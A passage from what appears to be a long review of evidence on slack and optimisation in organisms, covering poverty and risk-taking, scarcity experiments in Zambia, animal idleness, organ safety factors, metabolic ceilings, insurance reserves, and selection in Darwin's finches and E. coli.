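| Lowest 5% by objective resources | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Lowest 5% by subjective resources | 23.7% | 12% |

Even among people who felt least secure, twice as many refused every gamble as gambled often. The 12% who gambled often amount to about 29 answers, some of which probably came from the same people in different months. The model predicts few desperate people in such a sample, but this also means that the evidence for desperate gambling comes from a small group.

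Poverty may not have caused these differences in risk-taking. Keen gamblers may become poor by losing, and very cautious people may become poor by passing up good opportunities. Du Buisson de Courson replies that people's risk-taking changed too much from month to month to be a fixed trait, and that people tended to take less risk when their own resources fell. The second finding fits the cautious side of the V, but it doesn't show that desperation makes people take more risk.

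Some poor participants might also have misunderstood the questions, but poor participants gave no more inconsistent answers than others. Du Buisson de Courson also looked at choices between €100 now and a larger sum in 90 days. If poverty made people answer carelessly, both extreme patience and extreme impatience should be more common among the poor. Only extreme impatience was more common with the subjective measure of poverty, but both were somewhat more common with the objective measure, so this check did not fully rule out careless answers.

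Mood could bias the subjective measure, since anxious people might both rate their finances as worse than they are and be readier to gamble. But people also know about their savings, relatives and coming bills, which the objective measure left out. The study does not establish whether the V-shape appeared only with the subjective measure because that measure was better or because mood affected it.

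Unlike birds that starve, people who fall below the desperation threshold usually survive, so researchers can still question them. But people can also drop out of a study. In the survey's last month, 216 of the 240 British participants responded, but only 157 of the 232 French participants did. If people in the worst trouble were the first to stop answering, the survey missed some of those most relevant to the model.

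### Games, farms and paydays

In the laboratory, researchers can set the threshold themselves. In a 2001 experiment by Pietras and Hackenberg, three American adults pressed buttons to earn points, and received money only if they reached a minimum. They favoured a button with a fixed yield when it would get them to the minimum, and one with a variable yield when the fixed one would not. Mishra and Lalumière had 115 Canadian students gather imaginary apples to "survive the week" and earn $2. The more likely the students were to fall short with a low-variance tree, the more often they chose a high-variance one.

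Du Buisson de Courson lists nine such studies, and all found at least some of the predicted switching. In one, only men took more risks when behind a fictitious competitor. In another, by Radkani and colleagues, players stole points from one another more often when below the minimum. These results are much more uniform than those from animals. One likely reason is that the experimenters told players exactly what they needed and paid them nothing if they fell short, whereas a junco has to learn the odds and may not know its threshold. The games show that people can adjust their risk-taking to a threshold when they know where it is.

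Mishra and colleagues also compared the effect of need with that of wording. Prospect theory predicts that people gamble more when a choice is described in terms of losses rather than gains. The experiments confirmed this, but whether people had enough to meet the requirement affected their choices considerably more.

Farmers in twentieth-century Bangladesh could grow rice to eat or jute to sell, and choosing jute made the amount of food they ended up with two to three times as variable from year to year. Kunreuther and Wright found that farmers with medium-sized farms planted jute on a smaller share of their land than those with large farms, as we would expect if they were being cautious. But farmers with the smallest farms also planted a large share. Jute often brought in more food on average, so they may have chosen it for that reason rather than because it was riskier.

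Ruth Mace studied African herders who could keep camels, which tolerate drought, or sheep and goats, which are riskier but more productive. In three of four groups, the poorest households kept mostly sheep and goats. In a model that Mace developed with Houston, this is the best choice for a family with a very small herd, because the herd needs to grow quickly. But a family with few animals may be unable to afford a camel, so keeping sheep and goats may not reflect its attitude to risk.

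Welfare payments allow a more direct test, because recipients run short of money just before each payment. Akesaka and colleagues found that Americans and Japanese who relied on regular payments became more willing to take risks as the next one approached. But the gambles were imaginary and concerned lifetime income, which a shortage lasting a few more days gives people little reason to risk. Du Buisson de Courson suggests that being short of money puts people in a risk-taking frame of mind, which then affects unrelated decisions. Taking more risks when short of money would then be a useful rule that works badly in an unusual situation.

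Carvalho, Meier and Wang looked for the same effect in two groups of relatively low-income Americans and found no difference in risk-taking before and after payday. If desperation affects only choices that could lift a person over the threshold, it should have little effect on the small-stakes gambles they used. But then it should not have affected Akesaka's gambles over lifetime income either.

The desperation threshold model can accommodate many results. A loss of income could make a person more cautious or more reckless, depending on where they started relative to the threshold, and researchers rarely know where the threshold is. Studies of natural disasters and civil unrest have found both increases and decreases in risk-taking. Du Buisson de Courson argues that the model would still fail if risk-taking were unrelated to resources, or highest among people with middling resources. Researchers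 could test it more strictly by estimating each person's threshold before offering gambles.

### Consistent choices in Zambia

An optimiser with fixed aims should value the same thing the same way however it is presented, but most people don't. For example, they tend to value an object more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. Fehr, Fink and Jack (2022) found in *Poor and Rational* that scarcity weakens this effect among small-scale farmers in Zambia.

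According to a 2020 draft of the study, interviewers visited 3,059 households in 175 villages and gave each a small item, chosen at random, as thanks for completing a survey. In the most common version of the experiment, the item was a packet of either washing powder or salt, each worth about a fifth of a day's wage. At the end of the interview, the participant could swap it for the other item.

If owning an item did not change how much people valued it, half of the participants should have swapped. Suppose a share *q* of them prefers salt. Half of them start with washing powder and should swap, which is *q*/2 of all participants. Half of the rest start with salt and should also swap, which is (1 − *q*)/2. The total is 1/2 whatever the value of *q*. Only 35% swapped. Of every 100 participants, about 50 started with the item they liked less, and at least 15 of those kept it.

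Fehr and colleagues compared how likely households were to swap under three kinds of scarcity. The poorest fifth of households were about 5 percentage points more likely to swap than the richest fifth. Households were 7 to 12 points more likely to swap in the hungry season, when food from the last harvest runs low, than after harvest. The difference was largest in an experiment with loans, where households with no access to a loan were about 18 points more likely to swap than those that had received a loan of grain or cash in the previous three weeks.

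Scarcity may have this effect because it makes each choice more important. A household that can easily buy more salt loses little by keeping a packet it should have swapped. To test this explanation, Fehr and colleagues offered some participants a choice between a solar lamp and cash, each worth $14, over 20 times as much as the usual items. Swapping rose by about 10 percentage points, roughly as much as in the hungry season. This fits the idea, which McNamara and Houston applied to foraging, that animals make fewer errors when errors do more harm. But a lamp differs from a packet of salt in more than price, so the higher value may not be the only cause.

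### Context effects and attention

In *Scarcity Frames Value*, Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan (2015) found a similar pattern in the US. They asked people to imagine lying on a beach and to name the most they would pay for a beer that a friend would fetch from either a fancy hotel or a run-down grocery shop. The beer is the same, so the seller should not affect its value to the drinker. In a large, nationally representative sample, people with above-median incomes offered $6.80 for the hotel beer and $5.46 for the shop beer. Those with lower incomes offered $6.21 and $5.71, a difference that was not statistically significant.

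The gap between the two groups was smaller in larger samples. The extra amount that higher-income people would pay for the hotel beer exceeded the extra amount that lower-income people would pay by $2.81 among 149 people, $1.07 among 578 and $0.84 among 1,898. The first study therefore probably overstated the effect, although the effect remained in the largest sample.

Shah and colleagues think that people who are short of money consider what else they could buy with it, and so pay less attention to irrelevant cues. In another study, lower-income people were more likely to say that what else they could buy would influence the price they named. The effect also appeared when experimenters created scarcity by giving some players of a trivia game 75 seconds and others 250. Players with 250 seconds thought losing 10 seconds was worse when they compared it with the time for one round than with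 the time for the whole game. Players with 75 seconds judged the loss about the same either way.

Scarcity did not make people more consistent in every respect. An arbitrary number mentioned beforehand had a similar influence on the prices that lower- and higher-income people offered. The two groups also responded similarly to a problem about replacing a lost theatre ticket, and to one whose wording makes an outcome seem more certain than it is. *Scarcity improves economic valuations when cognitively salient*, a later preregistered experiment with 3,442 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, again found that the usual effects of context tended to be smaller under scarcity.

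Other research suggests that scarcity makes people think less well. Mani and colleagues argued in 2013 that money worries take up attention people need for other tasks. The psychology website Psyciencia describes an experiment in which people imagined paying for repairs. Imagining a $1,500 bill lowered the test scores of the poorer half of participants by the equivalent of 13 IQ points, but did not affect the scores of the richer half.

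Fehr and colleagues gave some of the Zambian farmers similar tests during real shortages. Wealthier farmers scored higher, but scores did not clearly change with the season or with access to loans, and did not predict who would swap. A lasting difference between rich and poor may therefore have causes other than a current shortage of money. Fehr and colleagues also cite an experiment in India by Kaur and colleagues, in which workers paid only at the end produced less than those who received half their wages midway. There were some signs that the workers paid only at the end were less attentive.

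Scarcity could have both effects. Mullainathan and Shafir, who co-wrote the Shah and Mani papers, proposed that it narrows attention to immediate needs. This narrower focus would help a farmer choose between salt and washing powder but might worsen decisions about next year's crops. The Zambian experiment tested only immediate choices, so its results do not show that hungry farmers make better decisions in general.

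### Felt need and the limit of survival

The threshold in the desperation threshold model marks felt need rather than death. Du Buisson de Courson counts whatever people require to be respectable members of their society as a basic need, and quotes Adam Smith's example of a labourer who would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The income people consider necessary rises with their actual income, though only about half as fast. The limits on blood glucose do not move in this way when a person gets used to eating more.

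The curve also flattens below the two thresholds for different reasons. A bird that dies overnight has nothing more to lose, whereas a person who can't pay the rent usually survives but may have little more to lose because the state or relatives will provide a minimum. The person can therefore have wide survival slack at the point where the model predicts desperate gambling.

In *Living on the Edge* (2026), Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Britain and interviewed 14 people on very low incomes in France to study how people experience these limits. Most of those just above the threshold were cautious. Risky or antisocial behaviour such as stealing was rare, and occurred only in severe hardship without any outside support. Many participants relied on other people or institutions when money ran out, so income alone was a poor guide to how much slack they had. Nettle, who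 helped to develop the model, also co-authored this study, so it is not an independent test.

For other organisms, the human studies are most relevant to thresholds above the limit of survival, such as the energy an animal needs to breed. The Zambian results also suggest that choices can become more consistent as they become more important, well before survival depends on them. But no household's survival depended on which packet it kept, so the experiment does not test whether organisms behave as optimisers near the limit of survival.

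A study by Caballero in very poor neighbourhoods of Bogotá came closer to a biological limit. Caballero calculated the income people needed to avoid malnutrition, and found that people just below that income took more risks. The sample of 87 adults was too small for a firm conclusion, and a malnourished person may still be far from death.

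## Measurements of spare time and spare capacity in organisms

The animal experiments controlled the food supply, so they show how animals behave at a given distance from starvation but not how often wild animals are that close to it. To test the interior claim, biologists have measured what organisms leave unused on an ordinary day, such as time, bone strength or protein.

### Idle hours

Many animals spend a large part of their active time doing nothing, as the ecologist Joan Herbers noted in *Time resources and laziness in animals* (1981). She explained this with a model that involves no optimisation. The animal in the model works like a thermostat, starting to look for food when it is hungry and stopping when it is full.

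A simple version with invented numbers has two states, hungry and full, and the animal forages only when hungry. In any hour, a hungry animal has a 50% chance of filling its gut, and a full one has a 12.5% chance of becoming hungry again. In the long run the animal must switch equally often in both directions, so the share of time it spends foraging, *s*, satisfies 0.5*s* = 0.125(1 − *s*), which gives 20%. If food is half as easy to find, the hungry animal's chance of filling its gut falls to 25% and the share rises to 33%. If food is a tenth as easy to find, the chance falls to 5% and the share rises to 71%.

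In the model, animals are idle whether or not rest benefits them. Herbers suspected that it often doesn't. The National Wildlife Federation's *Life in the Slow Lane* quotes her definition of laziness as "the lack of functional significance for idle periods". Laziness in this sense is hard to establish, because a biologist would have to rule out every function that rest might have.

More recent studies have recorded how long various mammals are inactive. *Camera‐trap data do not indicate scaling of diel activity and cathemerality* (Clauss, Scriba and colleagues, 2021) estimates the active hours of 28 species from a year of automatic photographs taken in Lake Manyara National Park, Tanzania. The table combines these estimates with results from *The behaviour and activity budgets of two sympatric sloths*, *Behavioral adjustments and support use of François' langur in limestone habitat* and *Male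 blue wildebeest increase activity during the rut*.

| Animals | Average share of time inactive | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Three-toed sloths (*Bradypus*) | 86% | 49–97% among eight individuals |
| Two-toed sloths (*Choloepus*) | 73% | 38–95% among four individuals |
| François' langurs (resting only) | 60% | 26–80% among months |
| Herbivores at Lake Manyara | 57% | 35–85% among 17 species |
| Predators and insect-eaters at Lake Manyara | 60% | 47–71% among 11 species |
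| Male blue wildebeest | 5% | 3–11% among three periods around the breeding season |

The male wildebeest in the last row were inactive for only 1.2 hours a day, but Clauss and colleagues estimated that wildebeest at Lake Manyara were inactive for 15 hours, so the last row may not be a clear exception to general idleness. Breeding males may be unusually restless, but part of the difference probably comes from the different ways of measuring activity. Wildebeest spend hours chewing the cud, often while resting. A camera triggered only by passing animals does not record this, while researchers using other methods may count it as activity.

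The photographs also give only relative activity, so Clauss and colleagues assumed that every animal of a species is active at the species' busiest time of day. If only 80% are, herbivores average about 8.3 active hours a day instead of 10.3, and the animals have even more idle time than the table shows.

Comparing animals of different sizes is another way to look for a shortage of time. In *On the scaling of activity in tropical forest mammals*, Cid, Carbone and colleagues predicted from energy needs that a carnivore ten times as heavy as another should be active for about 60% longer. The actual difference was about 15%. Larger carnivores may therefore have time to spare, but they may also meet their greater energy needs in other ways, such as by catching larger prey.

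### Full stomachs

An animal that isn't foraging may be waiting for its last meal to digest. In *When carnivores are "full and lazy"*, Jeschke (2007) modelled a predator that takes *b* hours to catch and eat each prey animal and *c* hours to digest it, and that can do other things while digesting. If prey is so abundant that searching takes no time, the predator can eat one animal every *c* hours, and a fraction 1 − *b*/*c* of its time is spare. For example, if catching and eating take two hours and digestion takes eight, 75% of the predator's time is spare.

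When prey is scarcer, searching uses up some of this time. If *x* is the density of prey and *a* is the area the predator effectively searches per hour, finding the next animal takes 1/(*ax*) hours on average. Spare time begins where 1/(*ax*) + *b* = *c*, so the threshold density is 1/(*a*(*c* − *b*)). A predator that effectively searches half a square kilometre an hour reaches this threshold when there is one prey animal for every three square kilometres. A predator that takes longer to catch and eat its prey than to digest it never has spare time of this kind, however much food there is.

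Jeschke also compared how much prey 16 species of carnivorous birds and mammals killed in the wild with how much they needed. On average, the predators failed to meet their needs in 12% of cases, roughly met them in 27% and exceeded them by more than 10% in 61%. Wolves fell short in only one of 38 cases, but Arctic skuas, which are seabirds, fell short in both of their cases. Jeschke cites similar evidence from stomachs, which were empty in an average of 13% of lizards and 16% of fish.

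These figures support the interior claim for food, but less strongly than they seem to. Predators don't eat everything they kill, since scavengers take some of it. An average over weeks can also hide several days without food, which might matter little to a wolf but would kill a small bird. Because researchers count only survivors, a species could suffer occasional famines that kill many individuals and still appear well fed in most samples.

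### Organs with capacity to spare

Engineers describe a structure's spare strength by its safety factor, the load that would break it divided by the load they expect it to carry. A passenger lift's cable has a safety factor of about 12. Hicks and Wang, in *Safety factors as a ‘design’ principle of animal form and function* (2021), trace the idea in biology to a 1906 lecture by the physician Samuel Meltzer. The zoologist Robert McNeill Alexander revived it for bones in 1981, and Jared Diamond later applied it to organs such as the gut.

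Alexander divided a bone's strength by the greatest load it has to withstand, whereas Diamond divided an organ's capacity by its normal load. For example, a bone that breaks under 4,000 newtons and carries 1,000 in a gallop and 400 in a walk would have a safety factor of 4 by Alexander's definition and 10 by Diamond's. Only Alexander's definition shows how much strength the animal never needs in ordinary life.

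Long bones commonly have safety factors between 2 and 5, even in strenuous activity. Researchers can find the load on a living animal's bone by measuring how much the bone deforms as the animal moves, but these measurements can be taken only at the surface of the dense outer bone (Biewener 1993, *Safety factors in bone strength*).

For other organs, removing part of the organ gives a rough estimate of its spare capacity. A person who donates a kidney retains normal kidney function, which implies a safety factor of at least 2. Removing one lung reduces a person's maximum rate of oxygen use by only about 20%. The pancreas has to lose about 90% of its normal output of digestive enzymes before the gut fails to absorb food properly, so its safety factor is about 10.

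The spare capacity in an organ with a safety factor of 2 can be useful because loads and strengths vary. Suppose the greatest load on a bone in a year averages 1 unit, the bone's strength averages 2, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.3. The load then exceeds the strength in about 0.9% of cases. With an average strength of 1.5, 12% of bones would break, and with an average of 2.5, only 0.02% would. Increasing the safety factor from 1.5 to 2 therefore prevents 11 breakages per hundred bones, but increasing it from 2 to 2.5 prevents fewer than one. Whether the second increase is worthwhile depends on how much the extra bone burdens the animal.

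Spare strength can be a large disadvantage in a tendon, because a thinner tendon stretches further under load and can store more energy for the next stride, although it is closer to tearing. Alexander found that tendons that work as springs in running animals have low safety factors. According to *Biomechanical consequences of scaling*, most tendons are nevertheless stronger than they need to be. We would expect this contrast if animals have less spare strength where it is a greater disadvantage.

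### Symmorphosis

In 1981 Richard Taylor and Ewald Weibel proposed that animals build no more of any structure than they need, a principle they called symmorphosis. It predicts that organs that work in a chain, such as those that carry oxygen from the air to the muscles, all have about the same maximum capacity. If the heart can deliver only three litres of oxygen a minute, lungs that could take up six would waste material.

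Weibel, Taylor and Hans Hoppeler tested this in 1991, partly by comparing athletic mammals with less athletic ones of similar size, such as dogs with goats. In the muscles, the amount of mitochondria (the parts of a cell that use oxygen to release energy) matched the animals' maximum oxygen use fairly well. The lungs did not fit the prediction, because they could take up more oxygen than the rest of the body could deliver or use. The excess might serve another purpose, since lungs also regulate blood acidity.

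This explanation shows why symmorphosis is hard to refute, since any excess capacity found in an organ may meet a need that nobody measured. Red blood cells, for example, can make far more of a protective molecule, NADPH, than they usually use. But calculations suggest that this capacity is only just enough for the sudden chemical attacks the cells suffer when they stick to certain immune cells.

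*Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* cites criticism by Carl Gans and by Theodore Garland and Patrick Carter, who argued that organs need only match well enough. An organ may also have excess capacity at one time and limit the animal at another. In *Loads, capacities and safety factors of maltase and the glucose transporter SGLT1* (2002), Lam, O'Connor and Diamond found that nursing mice ate four times as much maltose, a sugar, as mice that had never bred. A gut with a safety factor of 2 before breeding could handle only half of this load unless it grew or became more efficient. A researcher who measured the mice at only one stage of life could easily misjudge their slack.

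### The ceiling on energy use

Animals also have a limit on how much energy they can burn day after day without losing weight. Researchers express it as a multiple of the basal rate, the energy a body uses at complete rest. In *Sustained metabolic scope* (1990), Charles Peterson, Kenneth Nagy and Jared Diamond compared 37 species, including humans. None sustained more than about seven times its resting rate, and most sustained between 1.5 and 5 times that rate.

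In 2019 Caitlin Thurber and colleagues studied people who ran across the United States, covering about a marathon a day, six days a week, for several months. They combined the runners' energy use with data from shorter events and found that the maximum rate people can sustain falls with duration and levels off at about 2.5 times the basal metabolic rate. They suggested that the gut can't absorb enough food to support a higher rate for long. In 2025 Andrew Best and colleagues followed 14 elite endurance athletes, whose energy use averaged about 2.4 times the basal rate over a year but was far higher during races.

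Most people use between 1.5 and 2 times their basal rate, well below a ceiling of 2.5 times. For a person with a basal rate of 1,700 kilocalories a day, that ceiling is 4,250 kilocalories. If the person uses 1.7 times the basal rate on an ordinary day, or 2,890 kilocalories, they could burn another 1,360 every day without running down their reserves.

Athletes can go well above the ceiling for short periods. A day at six times the basal rate would use 10,200 kilocalories. If the gut absorbed at most 4,250, the other 5,950 would have to come from reserves, equivalent to about three quarters of a kilogram of body fat. The ceiling is therefore not in itself a viability limit, since an athlete can exceed it for days and a person with no food can starve without coming near it.

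### Spare room and idle protein in cells

*Slack in Cells, Slack in Brains* describes work by Chris Kempes and colleagues on how the contents of bacteria change with cell size. The smallest cells are almost full because DNA and the outer membrane take up so much of them. In the largest, ribosomes fill most of the space. The share of free space is greatest in between, at about the size of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The essay takes this as a sign that selection favours free space, but many other things vary with cell size, so a species may have evolved its size for another reason.

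The evidence about idle protein is more direct. When *E. coli* grows slowly, it has more ribosomes and related proteins than it needs. It could grow faster in constant conditions if it put those resources to better use. *Quantifying the benefit of a proteome reserve in fluctuating environments* (2017) uses a mathematical model to show that cells with a reserve can start growing quickly as soon as food becomes plentiful again, while cells without one first have to make the missing proteins.

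For instance, suppose that on poor food a cell without a reserve doubles every 10 hours and a cell with one doubles every 11 hours. When rich food arrives, both double every hour, but the cell with the reserve starts an hour sooner and so gains one doubling. Over a lean period of *L* hours, it falls behind by *L*/10 − *L*/11 = *L*/110 doublings. The reserve is therefore a net advantage if lean periods last less than 110 hours. If food returns once a day, the cell with the reserve leaves about 70% more descendants per cycle.

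Yeast can evidently also do without some of the protein it normally has. *Nitrogen limitation reveals large reserves in metabolic and translational capacities of yeast* describes an experiment in which yeast cells had to double about every three and a half hours to avoid being washed out of their vessel. As the experimenters gradually reduced the nitrogen that cells need to make protein, the cells' protein content fell substantially, but they kept growing at the same rate.

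Cells also have spare capacity for breaking down protein. Only about 20% of proteasomes, the structures that break down unwanted proteins, are at work in unstressed cells, according to *Protein Stability Buffers the Cost of Translation Attenuation following eIF2α Phosphorylation*. Proteasomes are large and take a lot of resources to make, so there is probably a reason that selection has left most of them idle.

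### Play

If animals have a surplus, they should give up some behaviours before others when food is short. The biologist Gordon Burghardt proposed in his surplus resource theory that play depends on having spare time and energy and being safe from immediate danger. This would explain why play is common in young mammals, whose parents feed and protect them.

Field studies support the link between food and play. John and Janice Baldwin watched squirrel monkeys for 261 hours in a forest in Panama where food was scarce, and saw no social play at all. Squirrel monkeys in other forests play a lot. The forests also differed in other ways, but Lynda Sharpe and colleagues tested the effect of food directly in 2002. When they gave young wild meerkats extra food, the meerkats played more.

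Animals may stop playing in hard times because play has no benefit, or because its benefits can wait. In Alaska, Robert and Johanna Fagen found that brown bear cubs that played more were more likely to survive, even after accounting for the cubs' condition and the supply of salmon. But Sharpe found that meerkats that had play-fought more as pups were no better at winning fights later. Play may benefit bears in a way that it doesn't benefit meerkats, or the Fagens' measure of condition may have missed differences in health that led some cubs to both play more and survive better.

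An animal that can stop playing without dying has survival slack. Whether it also has fitness slack depends on what it loses by not playing.

### The insurance objection

Biologists who think animals are close to the optimum can accept all these measurements. They can argue that capacity an animal doesn't use on most days may be the best preparation for a few bad ones. Rest may also have benefits, such as saving energy or avoiding predators. François' langurs, for example, rested more in very hot or very cold weather than at moderate temperatures.

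Jeschke makes a related argument about digestion. It draws on the biologist Edward O. Wilson's principle that animals' use of time and energy evolves to suit the hardest periods. A large gut takes a lot of energy to maintain and is of little use when food is scarce. If selection has favoured a small gut for that reason, the animal will fill it quickly when food is plentiful and then have spare time while it digests. Guts can grow, but often too slowly to take advantage of the extra food. A red knot, a shorebird, needs 8 to 20 days to double its gizzard from 4 to 8 grams. Jeschke adds that Wilson's principle does not account for fat and stored food, which let animals save a surplus for harder times.

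A calculation with invented numbers shows how much idle capacity can be worth keeping as insurance. An animal can build up to four blocks of extra capacity, and each block reduces its expected number of offspring by 1% every year. The animal needs the first block in one year out of 5, and the others only in progressively worse years. If it lacks a block in a year when it needs it, its contribution to the next generation is halved.

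| Block | How often the animal needs it | Average yearly loss it prevents | Yearly cost | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 year in 5 | 10% | 1% | Yes |
| Second | 1 year in 20 | 2.5% | 1% | Yes |
| Third | 1 year in 50 | 1% | 1% | Makes no difference |
| Fourth | 1 year in 200 | 0.25% | 1% | No |

If the animal lives for two years, it has only about a 10% chance of ever needing the second block. A biologist who studied it from birth to death would probably never see it use that block, and could wrongly conclude that the block was surplus, when only the fourth block is a waste.

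The table's figures apply when bad years strike individuals separately. If a bad year affects a whole population at once, as a severe winter can, losses multiply across years and insurance becomes more valuable. A lineage without the third block keeps half its numbers in a bad year, while one with the block keeps 99% every year. The two do equally well if 0.5ᵖ = 0.99, where *p* is the chance of a bad year. This gives *p* = 0.0145, or one bad year in 69, so the block is now worth having.

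The insurance objection is compatible with the interior claim, because on an ordinary day an animal with two blocks of unused capacity can behave in many ways without dying. The objection challenges the further claim that behaviour or anatomy in the interior is not optimised for anything.

### Telling insurance from surplus

When conditions are good, spare capacity that protects an organism in a crisis looks the same as capacity it never needs. Researchers can tell them apart by removing the capacity and seeing how the organism fares in both good and bad conditions. If the capacity was protective, the organism should lose more in bad conditions than it saves in good ones. Organisms should also have more protective capacity where crises are more likely, and less where it takes more resources to maintain.

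Geneticists can delete yeast genes one at a time, and about 80% of the deletions have no obvious effect when the yeast grows in a rich medium. In *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast* (2008), Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew the deletion strains under more than a thousand combinations of chemicals and other stresses. 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one condition, so most of the genes that seemed dispensable in the rich medium are needed for normal growth in other conditions.

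The experiment is strong evidence against treating unused genes as surplus, but it does not show that each gene's benefit outweighs the burden of carrying it. Some of the chemicals were drugs that wild yeast would rarely meet. With over a thousand tests, a gene might also be useful in a condition so rare that it would resemble the fourth block in the table. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how often yeast encounters each condition in nature.

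Fat reserves can be used to test whether insurance grows with risk. *How foraging works* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2018) reports that small birds tend to store more food, and can become fatter, when their food supply is unpredictable. Insurance predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if fat is just what remains after a bird has eaten all it wants. Alexander noticed a similar pattern in bones, where safety factors tend to be low in the long bones, whose loads are predictable, and high in the skull, where a blow can come from any direction and a fracture is often fatal.

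In many ant and bee colonies, a large share of the workers, sometimes more than half, are idle for long periods. In *Who needs ‘lazy’ workers* (2017), Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus removed workers from colonies of the ant *Temnothorax rugatulus*. Idle ants started working after the most active ones were removed, but when idle ants were removed, no others became idle to replace them. So the idle ants can serve as a reserve, but the colony doesn't seem to restore that reserve, at least not in the short run.

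A simulation by Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2016), in *Lazy workers are necessary for long-term sustainability in insect societies*, suggests that such a reserve can be valuable. Simulated colonies lasted longer if their workers differed in how readily they responded to work, because the idle ones could take over from active ones. Idle bumblebees did not take over in experiments described by Bernadou and Jeanson (2024) in *Randomness as a driver of inactivity in social groups*. When researchers removed the most active bees and then increased the colony's need for defence or temperature control, the remaining bees that were already active worked harder, while the idle ones stayed idle.

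Bernadou and Jeanson suggest that many workers are idle because a colony can't control how good each new worker will be. For example, a colony might raise 100 workers, half of whom do 0.9 units of work when active and half 0.1. Raising a worker takes 1 unit of resources, keeping an active one takes 2, and keeping an idle one takes 0.4. If all of them work, the colony gets 50 units of work from 300 units of resources. If only the good ones work, it gets 45 from 220, which is 23% more work per unit of resources. The poor workers are then idle because using them would make the colony less efficient, not because it needs a reserve, so their idleness isn't a sign that the colony is far from its optimum.

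Activity budgets and counts of full stomachs can't separate these explanations alone, because they show what animals do and not what would happen if they had less time. An experiment could test this by adapting the closed economy, in which a rat has to work for all its food. If each pellet took more lever presses but contained enough extra energy to make up for the extra work, the rats would lose their idle hours without losing any energy. The experimenter could then expose them to cold or illness and compare their survival and breeding with those of rats that had kept their idle time. The spare hours were insurance if the rats without them did worse only under cold or illness, but if those rats did worse even in comfortable conditions, they had needed the rest all along.

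## Evidence from natural selection and experimental evolution

Animals can have food, safety and time to spare and still be replaced by competitors over many generations. Suppose two kinds of animal live equally comfortably, and neither ever comes close to starving, but one leaves 1% more offspring. If that kind starts as one animal in a thousand, it makes up half the population after about 690 generations, and all but one in a thousand after about 1,390.

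An animal can therefore have slack in survival without having slack in fitness. Its physiology determines what will kill it, but whether its descendants persist also depends on how many offspring its competitors leave. This does not contradict the interior claim, but anyone who adds that behaviour in the interior is not optimised for anything has to explain why competition has not removed the less successful behaviours. Competition might be too intermittent, or the remaining differences in reproductive success might be too small.

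### Crunches and the finch drought

The ecologist John Wiens argued in 1977 that competition is intermittent (summarised in Schoener 1982, *The Controversy over Interspecific Competition*). In his view, environments vary so much that populations are often smaller than their food supply could support, and species then compete little or not at all. They do compete during occasional "crunches", or periods of scarcity, but any effect of selection soon fades once food is plentiful again.

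A drought on Daphne Major, a Galápagos island of about a third of a square kilometre, let biologists study survival under harsh conditions. Only 24 mm of rain fell in the 1977 breeding season. By 1978 the number of medium ground finches had fallen by 85% and that of cactus finches by 66%, according to *Darwin's Finches (Geospiza) On Isla Daphne Major, Galapagos* (Boag and Grant, 1984).

Medium ground finches prefer small seeds. As these ran out, the birds turned to large, hard seeds, which only those with large beaks can crack. Large seeds made up 17% of their diet early in 1977 and 30% in June. Grant and Grant (2006), in *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches*, report that the selection differential, a measure of how strongly survival favoured deep beaks, was 0.80 standard deviations for males and 0.69 for females. These figures come from 219 measured birds. Among them,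 45% of the males and 42% of the females survived. Since the whole population fell by 85%, the measured birds either fared better than the rest or were followed for a shorter time.

When only hard seeds are left, nothing a small-beaked finch does can keep it alive. The drought therefore selected among finches partly on how their beaks set the limits of the viability kernel, rather than on how well they behaved at those limits. Survival did not guarantee offspring either. More males than females survived, and in 1978 some females bred with up to three males in succession. A healthy, well-fed male could still fail to breed if he could not find a mate.

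The drought supports Wiens's idea that a crunch can suddenly intensify competition, although much of the competition here was probably within rather than between species. His view that crunches have little lasting effect is less well supported. Grant and Grant, in *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin’s Finches*, found that selection acted on body size about once every three years, and that the next generation of medium ground finches changed as expected after the two strongest episodes. Selection was usually weaker than 0.15 standard deviations.

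Weak selection would take a long time to undo the effect of a crunch. Suppose a drought raises the average beak size by half a standard deviation. If each later episode of selection favours small beaks, lowering the average by 0.05 standard deviations, and offspring inherit 70% of that difference, each episode reverses 0.035 standard deviations of the increase. Returning to the starting point would take about 14 of these episodes in a row.

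Crunches may also be more common than Wiens thought. Schoener describes two lizard experiments in which species competed only in drought years, but droughts occurred roughly every other year. Most of the roughly 140 field experiments on competition between species done by the end of 1981 found competition in every year they covered. However, most were too short to detect much variation between years, and ecologists may tend to run such experiments where they already expect competition.

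Frequent selection does not necessarily bring a population close to an optimum, because the optimum can move. In 2003 and 2004 Daphne Major had another drought, with about as little rain as in 1977. This time, medium ground finches with large beaks were more likely to die. By then the island also had about 150 large ground finches, which crack hard seeds faster and had eaten much of the supply. Grant and Grant report 68 dead finches, all with empty stomachs, so the birds had probably starved. Average beak size fell by 0.70 standard deviations in the next generation, the largest evolutionary change in 33 years.

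No single beak is best for a medium ground finch on Daphne Major. *The classical case of character release* (Boag and Grant, 1984) describes the birds' size as a balance between selection for larger bodies in dry years and smaller ones in wet years, and interbreeding with a smaller species. A biologist who judged the birds by one year's food supply might conclude that selection had left them a lot of slack, when in fact it had repeatedly changed direction.

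The finches also responded to selection more predictably than many wild populations do. In *The Missing Response to Selection in the Wild*, Pujol, Blanchet and colleagues note that populations often fail to change as predicted even when selection acts on a trait that varies genetically. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of estimating selection and inheritance accurately, and partly to biological processes that interfere with the response.

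### Bacteria that evolved towards a predicted optimum

In a laboratory, biologists can keep the environment constant and calculate the optimum in advance. Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson did this in 2002 with *E. coli* bacteria. They used a model of its metabolism that treats growth as a problem of constrained optimisation. If *v* is the list of rates at which the cell's chemical reactions run, the model finds the rates that

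maximise *c*·*v*, subject to *Sv* = 0 and limits on *v*.

Here *c*·*v* is the rate at which the cell makes new cell material. The table *S* lists how much of each substance each reaction makes or uses, so *Sv* = 0 means the cell uses every intermediate product as fast as it makes it. The limits include how fast the cell can take up food and oxygen.

The model predicted growth well on several foods, but on glycerol the bacteria grew more slowly than predicted. To test whether the model was wrong or the bacteria had not yet adapted to glycerol, Ibarra and colleagues kept populations growing on it for 40 days, about 700 generations. The populations repeatedly evolved to the predicted growth rate.

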